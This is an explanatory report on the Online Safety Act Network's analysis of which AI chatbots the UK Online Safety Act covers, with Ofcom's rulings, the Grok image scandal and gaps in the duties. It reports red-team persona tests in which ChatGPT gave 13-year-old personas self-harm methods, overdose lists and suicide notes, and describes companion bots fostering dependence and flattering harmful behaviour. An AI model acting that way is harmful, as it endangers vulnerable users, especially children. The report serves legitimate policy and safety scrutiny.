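# The Online Safety Act Network on generative AI chatbots and the gaps in UK law

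## The Network and the law it analyses

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 ("the Act") places safety duties on certain online services, including social media platforms and search engines. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and writes the codes and guidance under it. The Online Safety Act Network ("the Network") is a civil society body that follows Ofcom's work on the Act. It analyses the law for charities, academics and campaigners, and coordinates their dealings with regulators, ministers and Parliament. By early 2026, its list of gaps in the Act included generative AI chatbots, which are programs such as ChatGPT and Grok that produce text or images in reply to what a person types.

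Chatbots fit the Act awkwardly because they make their own material, while Parliament wrote the main duties for services where people post things for one another to see or search for things that someone else has published. The policy work behind the Act began about six years before it became law in October 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last of those years. The Act still covers some chatbots, depending on how a company has built or packaged them.

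### Origins and people

The Network grew out of work at Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation. In 2018 Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a Carnegie UK trustee, proposed a statutory duty of care for online services. Their proposal became the framework for the UK Act, as the Network explained in its *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act*.

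A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to injure other people. In ordinary negligence law, the injured person enforces this duty by suing. Woods and Perrin wanted a regulator to enforce it instead. Each company would assess the risks that its design and business choices create, then reduce them. A company could get some moderation decisions wrong and still comply if its system for making them was good enough.

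One precedent was the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which Parliament passed after nearly 150 people died in the 1966 disaster at Aberfan, a Welsh mining village. The safety law of the day protected mine workers, and it did not cover the disaster because no worker was harmed. The Network sees this as showing the advantage of one general duty over many specific regimes. Chatbots raise a similar difficulty because the danger comes from a source that the drafters had not listed.

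Maeve Walsh directs the Network, and Woods is its principal adviser. According to the Network's *About us* page, Walsh spent 17 years in Whitehall, where her roles included leading the digital department's team responsible for the UK Digital Strategy. From 2018 to 2023 she worked with Woods and Perrin at Carnegie UK, where she brought campaigners together, advised parliamentarians and helped win government concessions on fraud, scam advertising and protections for women and girls. Woods is a former solicitor who received an OBE for the Carnegie work. According to Carnegie UK's *Online Safety Act Resource Page*, it closed the programme in October 2023. The Network started the same month. Reset, a non-profit that works on technology regulation, supports the Network.

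Few people know the Act better than these two, but they are also judging a law they helped to bring about. In November 2026, Woods told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026) that her support for the duty-of-care approach might carry some bias.

The Network had over 60 member organisations, campaigners and advocates in July 2024, according to Woods and Walsh's response to Ofcom, *Protection of Children Consultation*. By March 2026 it had grown to 80 or more organisations and individuals, from the largest national charities to single academics, according to Walsh's presentation *The Online Safety Act*. Members also file their own consultation responses, so a Network paper does not commit every member to each point in it. Besides its own consultation responses, the Network publishes explainers on parts of the Act, joint statements, a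 library of reference documents and a fortnightly newsletter.

### What the Act requires

The Act regulates three kinds of service:

- A user-to-user service is one on which a user can encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared. Social media platforms, forums and dating apps are the usual examples.
- A search service is, or includes, a search engine that searches more than one website or database.
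- A service that publishes pornographic content itself, as opposed to hosting what its users upload, has a separate duty to keep children out by means of "highly effective" age checks.

User-to-user and search services carry the main safety duties. They must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on the service, take measures to reduce that risk, and keep records of what they have done. Illegal content is content that amounts to a criminal offence the Act covers. The duties are stronger for priority offences, which Parliament listed in the Act's schedules and which include terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud, stalking and threats to kill. A user-to-user service must work to prevent people from encountering content that amounts to a priority offence and minimise the time it stays up.

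Search services have lighter duties. Walsh noted in the Online Safety Act Network's *A guide to the OSA and its implementation* (2025) that they must mitigate risk and make priority content less visible, but do not have to take it down. A chatbot's duties therefore depend on which kind of service it counts as, as well as on whether the Act covers it at all.

A second set of duties protects children, and applies to any user-to-user or search service that children are likely to use. The Act sorts harmful content into tiers. The top tier includes pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and user-to-user services must prevent children from encountering it. The next tier includes bullying, violent content, hatred based on protected characteristics and dangerous stunts, and services must protect children at risk of harm from it. A residual class covers any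 other kind of content that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". This class seems broad enough to include new harms, but it covers content rather than a service's design.

Ofcom turns these duties into codes of practice, which set out measures a company can adopt. A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the relevant duties, even if its own risk assessment found dangers that the codes' measures don't address. Woods and Walsh call this a safe harbour, and it is why the Network puts so much effort into what Ofcom includes in the codes and what it leaves out.

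The maximum penalty is £18 million or 10% of a company's global revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom can also ask a court to order other businesses to withdraw their services from an offending site or block access to it. The Act gives individual users no right to sue, and Ofcom does not resolve individual complaints, although approved bodies can bring a "super-complaint" about a problem across the market.

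The illegal content duties have applied since March 2025 and the children's duties since July 2025. Further duties for the largest services, such as those on fraudulent advertising and transparency reports, are still to come after a legal challenge to the size thresholds. In *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Woodhouse (2026) expected full implementation by mid-2027. Walsh had earlier expected it in 2028, five years after the Act became law.

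Woods and Perrin had wanted to regulate systems. Parliament kept the risk assessments but tied them to types of content, a change that matters for chatbots because nobody can tell which rules apply until they have classified the content. In its Australian submission, the Network complained that this draws attention towards removing content, and that a content-based model makes it hard to consider harms that come purely from design, such as features that make a product addictive. It also advised the Australians to describe the functions that create a risk rather than name types of service as people currently understand them. The UK Act does name types of service, which is largely why there is argument about which chatbots it covers.

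### Generative AI in the Network's publications

In 2024 the Network treated AI mostly as a side issue, and what it wrote about AI pointed to other laws.

Its longest statement of principle that year was the July response to Ofcom's plans for protecting children. Woods and Walsh did not name AI in any of the ten issues they listed in their outline, but their main recommendation would matter a good deal for a chatbot. They drafted a passage for Ofcom's codes that would require every service to test functionalities, algorithms and other features during design and development to see whether they were likely to contribute to harm. The results would feed into the risk assessment. The company would then have to respond to what it found by redesigning the feature, limiting access to it or, if the danger was severe enough, withdrawing it. It would also have to measure whether the response had worked.

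This approach, called safety by design, means assessing and reducing a product's risks before release instead of removing harmful content afterwards. Woods published an explainer on it, *Safety by Design*, on 22 October 2024.

The Online Safety Act Network's *The Online Safety Act* (2024), published later the same month for the law's first anniversary, was the first of these publications to deal directly with AI harms. It surveyed other bills that backbenchers and opposition parties might use to close loopholes. For harms from AI-enabled products, the Network suggested the Product Safety and Metrology Bill, again through safety by design. For deepfakes and other AI-generated content, it suggested the Crime and Policing Bill, reasoning that the Act's illegal content duties depend on the criminal law, so gaps in the offences leave people less protected. The Network also mentioned a future AI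 Safety Bill but had little hope for it, since the minister had been assuring technology companies that it would be narrow.

The Network was following Ofcom's thinking on chatbots in these months. Its library, *OSA Reference Materials*, includes the open letter on generative AI and chatbots that Ofcom sent to UK service providers on 8 November 2024. It also includes two Ofcom discussion papers from July 2024, one on deepfakes and the other on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. But none of the 14 guides in the Network's *Explainers* collection, which date from October 2023 to February 2025, has AI or chatbots in its title. They cover topics such as the search duties, the user-to-user duties, suicide forums, disinformation and enforcement.

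A chatbot experiment credited to the Network in Parliament was probably another group's work. In the Lords, in a *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* published by Parallel Parliament, Viscount Colville of Culross said the Network had opened a ChatGPT-5 account in the persona of a 13-year-old and had a troubling exchange within two minutes. Another peer, in a discussion that Westminster Brief published as *Artificial Intelligence*, attributed a similar test, also with a 13-year-old persona, to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that investigates online platforms. In that account, ChatGPT explained within two minutes how to cut oneself "safely", listed pills for an overdose within 40 minutes, and wrote suicide notes after 72. Colville probably mixed up the two names, since the Center often runs such experiments and the Network's usual work is legal analysis.

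### From side issue to campaign

Walsh first published her guide to the Act in February 2025 and updated it on 4 March. The guide divides the regime's failings into two kinds.

Walsh wrote that many of them stemmed from Ofcom's narrow interpretation of the Act. On this view, Parliament had already given the regulator most of what it needed, but the regulator was not using it. Ministers could help by clarifying or tightening the requirements, and Walsh attached a list of targeted amendments that would do this.

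The remaining gaps called for a slower process of new policy, consultation and then legislation, either to amend the Act or to sit alongside it. Walsh gave three examples. The first was the online hate and false information that spread during the Southport riots of summer 2024. The second was the country's "epistemic security", roughly the public's ability to trust what it reads and hears, which she thought was at risk from Elon Musk's hostility and Meta's weakening of its user protections. The third was children's smartphone use and screen time, parts of which a private member's bill from the MP Josh MacAlister was due to address. Chatbots were not on the list and were evidently not her main concern, but because these were only examples, the omission does not show that she thought the Act dealt with chatbots adequately.

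Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot that is part of Musk's platform X, to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Hersey (2026), in *Campaigners to meet UK lawmakers to discuss stronger online safety laws*, reported on 26 January that parliamentarians with experience of technology legislation were due to meet the Network that day to hear its ideas for strengthening the law. He connected the meeting to the outrage over Grok.

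The affair also moved chatbots towards the second of Walsh's two kinds of gap. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports that Ofcom admitted it lacked the power to deal with the scandal because of limits in how the Act applies to chatbots. That cannot have been the whole position, since Walsh's March slides list an Ofcom investigation into the risk assessments for X and Grok. Even so, Ofcom's admission gives campaigners a strong reason to go to Parliament.

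In those slides Walsh put "Grok, AI chatbots etc" first among her examples of emerging gaps in the Act. She listed AI and chatbots again among the gaps that affect children, along with livestreaming, addictive features and the lack of individual redress. She referred her audience to a 10 Point Plan of measures. She also repeated the older complaints that Ofcom was too cautious and too slow, and that it had overlooked safety by design.

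The Network wanted new law, but when ministers sought a power in March 2026 to amend the Act by regulations, Woods objected that they could use it to add as many unforeseen rules as they wished.

In November 2026, Woods told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that she had made assumptions, perhaps unfounded, about how far Ofcom would go without an explicit steer in the legislation. Ofcom had concentrated on takedown systems and age checks, which the Act specifically mentions. If that is how Ofcom works, the two kinds of gap are harder to separate, because a power that it reads narrowly needs new wording from Parliament almost as much as a power that it does not have. Woods still argued against starting again with a different kind of law. She said that companies that expect an entirely new regime have less reason to comply with the present one, and that enforcement had only just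 begun.

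## Which chatbots the Act covers

Ofcom set out its reading of the Act's scope after two incidents in 2024. An American teenager died after forming a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Then users of a chatbot platform made "virtual clones" of dead children, including Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 after seeing self-harm material online, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered at 16. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), dated 8 November, lists the features that would bring a chatbot under the Act.

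The letter described only the chatbots that the Act covers. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), published thirteen months later on 18 December 2025, listed what falls outside it. A chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content. A single feature can therefore bring a product under the Act, and a company can take it out again by removing that feature.

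### User-to-user services

Under section 3 of the Act, a service is user-to-user if it makes it possible for one user to encounter another's content. The test doesn't depend on whether the person who posted the content wanted others to see it, or whether anybody saw it, according to *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Some simple services are exempt, such as those where the only user content is email or text messages.

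In its letter, Ofcom identified two chatbot designs that meet the test. One is a group chat where several people talk to a chatbot at once and each can see what it produces for the others. The other is a platform where people build chatbots and make them available to other users.

The Act also covers AI-generated material that someone posts on an ordinary social media site. Section 55(4)(a) treats content that a user makes with software or an automated tool as the user's own, so the same rules apply to a fraudulent deepfake as to a fraudulent filmed video. *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the duties as technology neutral for this reason.

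That neutrality covers how people make content but not how it reaches people, which is where most chatbots fail the test. Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director of online safety strategy delivery, told MPs on 29 April 2025 that merely chatting with a chatbot was "probably not a form of interaction captured by the Act" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said later in the session that the Act was designed for content that users of a service share with one another.

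A person talking to ChatGPT is not interacting with another user. Section 55 allows a bot to count as a user only if it interacts with user-generated content and the service provider does not control the bot. A company's own chatbot fails the second condition.

The first of four products that show how the tests work is a library of user-made characters. A user writes a character's personality, gives it a name and a picture, and publishes it for others to talk to. Ofcom treats the platform as a user-to-user service, and also treats everything the character then produces as user-generated content. The government takes the same view of the platform. In an August 2025 answer published by Parallel Parliament, ministers counted services with user-made chatbots among those the Act regulates.

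Cody Rei-Anderson, a lecturer in law and technology at Edinburgh Napier University, doubts Ofcom's second step. Rei-Anderson points out in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026) that section 55(3)(b) requires that another user may encounter the content by means of the service. A reply in a private conversation between one person and a bot probably does not meet that requirement.

Ofcom's possible answer is that the character's creator has applied an automated tool, so the character's replies are arguably the creator's content, and the person chatting is the other user who encounters them. This reasoning is strained when the creator wrote three lines of description and the company's model wrote everything else. Even if that objection succeeds, the Act would still cover the platform, because the character's name, picture and description are content that one user uploads and others see. The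 objection affects which of the platform's content the duties apply to.

Whether the Act covers a chatbot can depend on sharing alone. Someone who makes a character and talks to it privately has not shared anything. If the platform lets them publish that character, the platform becomes a user-to-user service, even though the model and the conversation may be the same. Making conversations public has a similar effect. Taylor Wessing thinks Meta AI would probably satisfy the test because Meta made users' conversations public. The Network advised the Australian government to describe the functions that create a risk. Chatbots illustrate why, because section 3 describes sharing, while much of the danger in a chatbot comes from the software's replies.

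The Act can also cover a chatbot that is part of a larger service. In the Lords debate on the Crime and Policing Bill, published by Parallel Parliament, Viscount Colville said that 31% of under-18s used Snapchat's My AI and 32% used Google's Gemini. My AI is part of a messaging app that is already a user-to-user service. Gemini is a separate product, so the Act has to cover it on some other basis.

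### Search services

The Act can also cover Gemini and its main competitors as search engines. Section 229 requires a search engine to search more than one website or database, which excludes the search box on a single shop's or newspaper's site. Taylor Wessing call the definition somewhat circular, since it comes close to defining a search engine as something that lets you search.

Ofcom reads the definition of a search service broadly. It includes AI tools that change or add to the results of an existing search engine, and standalone chatbots that give people live results from the internet. The letter gives the example of a chatbot that answers a person's health question by drawing on medical advice websites and patient forums.

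This covers a lot of the market. Rei-Anderson notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity have all been able to search the web for some time. The largest search services will also have further duties still to come. The Online Safety Act Network's March 2025 guide gave the proposed threshold as 7 million monthly UK users. A popular chatbot could easily reach that figure, but the duties would apply only if it counts as a search service.

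On Ofcom's reading, the Act therefore covers our second product, a chatbot that searches the live web. A company would have some grounds to dispute this, because many chatbots do not have their own search engine. They send a query to another company's search engine and write an answer from the results. Taylor Wessing treat it as an open question whether the chatbot's provider controls the search function or is just another customer of the search engine. In their view, the answer could decide whether the chatbot is a search service.

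The second weak point concerns who makes the search request. Section 57(3) describes search results as content presented in response to "a search request made by the user". A person using a traditional search engine types a query and receives a list of links. Chatbot users may instead describe a problem and leave the software to decide whether to search, what to search for and which pages to use. Rei-Anderson thinks it is unclear whether the results of such a search count as search results under the Act.

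Ofcom's reading seems better for the service as a whole, since a person who uses a chatbot to consult a dozen websites can search them in any ordinary sense. It is harder to apply to a single conversation, where the chatbot may answer one question from its training and the next from the live web. Only the second answer looks like search, and the user may hardly notice the change.

### Provider pornographic content

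The third test is in Part 5 of the Act, separate from the main safety duties. Section 79 defines "provider pornographic content" as pornographic content that the provider, or someone acting for it, publishes or displays on the service. This includes material that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user can see it. Of the three tests, only this one clearly covers a private exchange between a person and a chatbot. Section 81 contains the duty to check users' ages.

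The Online Safety Act Network guide describes Part 5 services as "commercial porn providers". Ofcom's 2024 letter applies Part 5 more widely, to any site or app with a generative AI tool that can produce pornographic material. A general-purpose image generator could therefore have the same age-check duty as a pornography site.

As worded, Ofcom's explainer puts a chatbot outside the Act only if it "cannot" generate pornography. Few image models could meet that standard literally, because users may find a prompt that gets round the refusal even when a company forbids pornography and trains its model to refuse. The company would reply that section 79 covers what it publishes or displays, and that a rare filter failure does not count as either. Ofcom does not say in the letter or the explainer how reliable a filter has to be.

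Part 5 also excludes text. Ofcom explains in a note to the letter that its duties apply to pornography in image, video or audio form. A chatbot can therefore write sexual messages to a child without coming under Part 5, as long as it sends no images, video or audio.

That matters most for the third product, a companion app with no sharing and no search. The standard example is Replika, whose users talk to an AI friend or partner and have no contact with one another. Taylor Wessing conclude that it is not a user-to-user service and compare it to a single-player game. The law firm CMS also say that such apps may fall outside the UK's online safety law. If the companion can produce explicit images, the provider must check ages. If it produces only text, none of the three tests applies, even if that text encourages a user to self-harm.

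Ofcom has begun to use the Act against AI services of this general type. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Novi Ltd over its Joi.com service, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. The case appears to be mainly about age checks. If so, it shows that the third test is useful but narrow, because Ofcom can examine whether children were able to access the service, but Part 5 contains no general duty that would let it examine how the chatbot treats its users.

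### Conflicting accounts in 2025

In 2025, ministers and Ofcom gave several different accounts of which chatbots the Act covers. At the April hearing, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, asked Bunting to confirm that large language models such as ChatGPT were not defined in any of the categories the Act regulates. He agreed, and added that their output would be covered where people shared it. She said this seemed a large gap, and he agreed.

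Bunting's answer was right about models, since the Act regulates services and has no category for the software underneath them. But he left out search services. Five months earlier, Ofcom had told companies that a standalone chatbot with live web results was a search service, which would cover ChatGPT when it searched the web. An MP who had heard only Bunting would reasonably have concluded that the Act applied to ChatGPT only when someone posted what it wrote.

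Campaigners were no clearer about it. The next day, in The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025), Andy Burrows called Ofcom's response "muddled and confused". Burrows is chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity set up in Molly Russell's memory.

The government was more confident than Ofcom that the Act covered generative AI. Onwurah's committee recommended legislation to cover generative AI platforms, but ministers rejected it, saying the Act already regulated AI-generated content and services. Mondaq's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* noted that this contradicted what Ofcom had told the committee. On 11 November 2025, Figueiredo (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that Ofcom had admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area. Bunting described Ofcom's approach as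 "case by case".

Onwurah raised the conflict in the Commons the following day, asking the minister Kanishka Narayan when the Act covered a chatbot's advice (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2025). He replied that chatbots with live search and user-to-user engagement were in scope. Later that month ministers received a written question about conversations that involve no search. Their reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Internet*, again described chatbots that let users share content and chatbots that search live websites. It also said that over 100,000 services were in scope, but that figure doesn't show which chatbots are excluded.

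The same reply did include the news that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had asked her department to look for gaps in the Act's coverage. CMS report that she also planned to ask Ofcom to set out clear expectations for the chatbots that the Act covers, and said that if the rest needed legislation, "that's what we'll do". Ofcom's explainer followed in December.

The two sides disagreed less about the law than their statements suggest. Ministers kept describing the chatbots that the Act covers, and Bunting was usually answering questions about those it may not cover, so both accounts can be true. But the government used the Act's existing coverage as a reason not to legislate, which did not address the committee's point about the chatbots that may fall outside it.

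### Grok

The fourth product, Grok, became a test of the Act's coverage within weeks of the explainer. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it through its account on the social media platform X, where it replies to users and its images can spread like any other post, or as a standalone chatbot with its own app and website.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about sexualised images, some of them of children, that people were making with the X account, and opened a formal investigation a week later. In a 15 January update to its announcement, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's statement that it had taken steps to stop the account from creating intimate images of people, but continued the investigation.

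On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained why it was investigating X and not xAI. X is a user-to-user service, so Ofcom could ask whether the company had properly assessed the risk of illegal images spreading there and whether it had removed them quickly. When someone makes the same image in the standalone app, no other user encounters it there, and the app has not found it by searching. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service in this case.

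The Act therefore treated pictures from the same model differently depending on where they appeared, though the woman or child pictured may suffer the same harm either way. If someone makes a picture in the app and later uploads it to X, X's duties apply to it there, but the Act's main duties did not apply when it was made.

Ofcom said in connection with its February decision that it was still demanding answers from xAI about the risks of its service, and was still considering whether to investigate its age checks under Part 5. Some summaries overstate the decision, including Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026), which lists it in its timeline as a finding that xAI is outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Grok's terms of service explicitly allow pornography, so Rei-Anderson has no doubt that the third test covers it. But an age check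 only keeps children away from the tool, and doesn't protect an adult whose photograph somebody else puts into it.

Two other laws do cover the standalone app. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into X and xAI on the same day. Its powers apply whether or not users share anything. John Edwards, the commissioner, had told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2025 that his office had jurisdiction over any processing of personal data, and that most of the generative AI products it had seen involved some. On 6 February it also became a crime to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. That offence applies to the person typing the prompt and does not make the app a user-to-user service.

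Ofcom continued to investigate X through the year. In February it announced a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October, the case is still open but narrower. Ofcom found that in certain circumstances accounts that had not passed an age check could still see pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. After X fixed the fault, Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about the children's duties, without making any finding on them, and kept the part about illegal content.

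That remaining part includes intimate images and child sexual abuse material, the subject of the January reports. Ofcom has not yet issued a provisional decision against X, which would set out its evidence and let the company respond. It said in October it aimed to publish a further update before the end of 2026.

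## What the duties miss when a chatbot is covered

Snapchat's My AI is part of a service subject to the Act's main safety duties. But those duties apply only to particular kinds of content, and much of what My AI writes may not qualify. This is partly because of the Act's wording, which Ofcom cannot change, and partly because of how Ofcom interprets it.

### Authorship

On a user-to-user service, the safety duties apply to content that users generate. Taylor Wessing point out that output from an account the provider controls is not user-generated, whether software or an employee writes it. The duties therefore cover a threat that one Snapchat user sends another, but probably not a reply from My AI.

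The risk assessment does not fill this gap. A provider can include its chatbot in the assessment, but sections 59(14) and 60(6) limit the relevant risks to those from illegal content and content harmful to children. Both terms here refer to user-generated content. A company could therefore record that its chatbot is dangerous and still have no content it must act on.

Risk assessments must also take account of the service's "algorithms", a word that Rei-Anderson notes appears 22 times in the Act without a definition. Parliament more likely meant the systems that choose what people see in a feed than language models, because the same provisions refer to how easily, quickly and widely content spreads.

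Whether a chatbot's replies are user-generated content depends on who applies the tool, not who owns it. If a shop hires a chatbot from a software company to answer customers on its social media page, the replies seem to count as the shop's own content. The result is odd on a platform with both user-made characters and a company character. Ofcom treats everything written by a character that a teenager made as user-generated, but the company's own character falls outside the definition even if it runs on the same model. The company therefore has less responsibility under the Act for what its own character writes, although it has more control over that character.

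Chatbots that count as search services may be better covered. Taylor Wessing note that the Act's definition of search results isn't limited to copies of other people's material. Rei-Anderson reads the duties more narrowly, as covering at most what the chatbot finds and not what the model generates. Taylor Wessing's reading fits the definition better when a chatbot summarises five medical websites, but it is hard to apply to an answer that the model writes from its training alone.

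This gap is in the Act's words. Ofcom has, if anything, read them generously by including the replies of user-made characters.

### Criminal intent

Content is illegal only if it amounts to an offence, and most offences require a state of mind, such as intending harm. Under section 192, a provider must have reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the state of mind. This is often easy when a person wrote the content, because a stranger on a forum who urges someone to kill themselves usually means it.

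Software has no intentions in law. Section 59(12) of the Act confirms that content from a bot or other automated tool can still amount to an offence, but Taylor Wessing observe that this deals with the conduct and leaves the mental element open. Under section 192(7), the provider must consider the person who actually controls the bot, if it knows who that is, or otherwise the person who may be assumed to control it. Taylor Wessing nonetheless conclude that the Act does not expressly settle whose state of mind counts. The person considered under section 192(7) may not have intended any offence.

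Encouraging suicide, a priority offence, shows the difficulty. In England and Wales, the offence requires an act that is capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide and is intended to do so. Suppose a 30-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she wants to die, and it replies that killing herself would be brave and suggests a method. The reply is clearly capable of encouraging suicide, and section 59(12) prevents the provider from disregarding the reply just because software wrote it.

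Whether the provider must treat the reply as illegal then depends on who controls the chatbot. If another user built the character and told it to push people towards suicide, the provider can infer intent and must treat the reply as illegal. If that user only described a melancholy poet and the model encouraged suicide without being told to, the provider has little basis for inferring intent. If the company runs the chatbot itself, it will cite its rules and training against such replies as evidence that it intended the opposite. The woman's own intent does not count either, because the offence concerns somebody else's suicide. The reply could therefore be lawful for the purposes of the Act, although the same words from the stranger on the forum would probably be illegal.

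Intent is harder to ascribe with generative AI than with older chatbots. Taylor Wessing think the case for intent is more convincing when a chatbot follows fixed rules, because its replies are more predictable. This is less of a problem for indecent images of children, where the image itself is most of the evidence.

The difficulty again comes from the Act and the criminal law it relies on, though Ofcom could have been clearer about the consequences. Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation complained in The Star in April 2025 that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties.

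The children's duties do not depend on intent. Taylor Wessing explain that they depend on the content's effect on children, regardless of who or what created it. A reply that encourages a 13-year-old to take their own life belongs in the most serious tier, whatever the intent. On a user-to-user service, however, the duties cover the reply only if it is user-generated.

### The ChatGPT persona tests

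The test that Viscount Colville credited to the Network matches one in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025). The Center had signed a Network statement on Ofcom's codes earlier that year, which may explain the confusion. Colville was probably also wrong to name the product as ChatGPT-5, because the Center's findings were in the news on 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.

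Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate created ChatGPT accounts for three 13-year-old personas, built around mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. The Center says they recorded conversations of up to two hours, guided by a fixed list of prompts. OpenAI's rules set a minimum age of 13 and required parental consent for under-18s, but the company did not verify ages or record consent.

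The researchers then sent the prompts repeatedly through the API, the connection that software developers use, and collected 1,200 responses. Education Week (2025) reported that there were 20 prompts for each persona, which works out to an average of 20 responses per prompt. The researchers judged 638 responses, or 53%, to be harmful. Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the research, gives a rate of 66% for the eating disorder prompts. Nearly half of the harmful responses also contained personalised suggestions for continuing the conversation.

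The Center chose prompts on dangerous subjects and graded the answers itself, so the 53% figure does not measure how often an ordinary teenager would receive harmful advice. The evidence is stronger for the kind of failure it found. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning, then produced detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury.

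In October 2025 the Center also reported sending the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the API used in the test lacked some of the protections in the ChatGPT app. The company has since replaced GPT-5 as well, so neither test shows how its current models behave with children.

The duties may not cover a reply that ChatGPT writes from its training rather than from a web search, even if it is as bad as the worst of these. Ofcom can regard ChatGPT as a search service and still struggle to show that OpenAI had a duty covering that reply.

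### Harm from design

The invitations to continue are a design choice, and such choices can do damage even when no one would remove any of the chatbot's messages. A companion app might tell a lonely teenager every night that it missed them, agree with whatever they say and present itself as the only one who understands. Each message is lawful and fairly harmless on its own, but together they may lead the teenager to withdraw from other people. Rei-Anderson makes the general point that chatbots can have harmful effects without generating harmful content.

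Many teenagers could be exposed to this kind of harm. The Center's report cites surveys in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion and about a third used such tools for emotional or social support. These figures don't show how many teenagers came to depend on the software.

The Network's main argument about design starts from section 1(3) of the Act, which says the duties aim to make services "safe by design". In *Safety by Design*, Woods argues that the rest of the Act should be read in light of this aim, which sets a minimum for what the duties require. She notes that Lord Parkinson, the minister who took the legislation through the Lords, told peers it was "not just a content Bill".

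Woods thinks a company should first try to remove a hazard, then manage what remains, and rely on remedies after the event only as a last resort. She accepts age checks as one measure but objects to companies using them to avoid changing a product's design, because excluding vulnerable people is not enough to make the product safe.

The product testing Woods recommends would suit chatbots, though she was not writing about them. Before release, a company could run long conversations with simulated lonely users, check whether the model discouraged them from seeing friends, and retrain it if so. A small-print warning about accuracy would not be an adequate substitute, and Taylor Wessing also consider such warnings inadequate under the existing duties.

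She acknowledges that section 1(3) does not expand the duties and that "safe" probably refers to the dangers the Act identifies, not to danger in general. If a model's tendency to agree leads it to praise a child's self-starvation, that tendency contributes to a listed harm, and Ofcom could ask covered services to test for it, subject to the authorship problem. Emotional dependence is not on the list, and it fits the residual class poorly because it builds up over a whole relationship. The gap on dependence therefore comes from the Act's wording, while Ofcom is more responsible for the failure to test for causes of listed harms.

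Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that Australia's lower house passed an amendment to the Digital Duty of Care Bill that would require services to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Children could still use AI. In Britain, the Molly Rose Foundation (2026) has asked for the Act's scope to include chronic risks to wellbeing and high-risk chatbots.

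### Ofcom's codes

The Network blames Ofcom for much of what the Act fails to achieve on design. In evidence on the draft codes, it said their safety by design foundations were weak, even though safe design was one of Ofcom's own intended outcomes. It was also dissatisfied with the final illegal content codes, published in December 2024. In the Network's *Statement on Ofcom's Illegal Harms Code of Practice*, 20 organisations and three individuals, including Woods, argued that Ofcom had interpreted the Act more restrictively than necessary and then set weak measures even within that interpretation.

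The signatories also complained that Ofcom had listened mainly to industry. After feedback from "a small number" of companies, Ofcom limited the requirement to take down illegal content swiftly to cases where this was "technically feasible". They warned that companies could exploit loopholes as technology changed.

For chatbots, the most serious problem is the safe harbour, which lets a company leave a risky design feature alone if the codes contain no measure against it. The Act creates the safe harbour, but Ofcom decides which measures go into the codes. In a passage quoted by the Online Safety Act Network, Ofcom acknowledged the concern about risks that the codes leave out but said that its approach remained consistent.

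The government made safety by design the first of its strategic priorities for online safety in July 2025, and also asked Ofcom to mitigate threats from AI-generated content. According to the Online Safety Act Network's *Response to Ofcom Plan of Work 2026/7*, Ofcom's draft plan for the year did not mention safety by design but mentioned "growth" 17 times. The plan's online safety section did not mention chatbots or AI, which appeared only in a half-page box elsewhere.

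According to the Network, Ofcom's leaders replied at a January event that the government's priorities informed everything Ofcom did, that the plan wasn't meant to cover everything, and that safety by design "ran through everything". The Network agreed that safe design was the purpose of the Act but saw no evidence that Ofcom was delivering it.

Counting words in Ofcom's annual plan is a poor way to judge the regulator, because the plan also has to cover broadcasting, telecoms and post. Ofcom had published its chatbot explainer only weeks earlier and was already investigating X. But neither the explainer nor the investigation required a company to test a chatbot's design before release, so the Network's complaint still holds despite Ofcom's reply.

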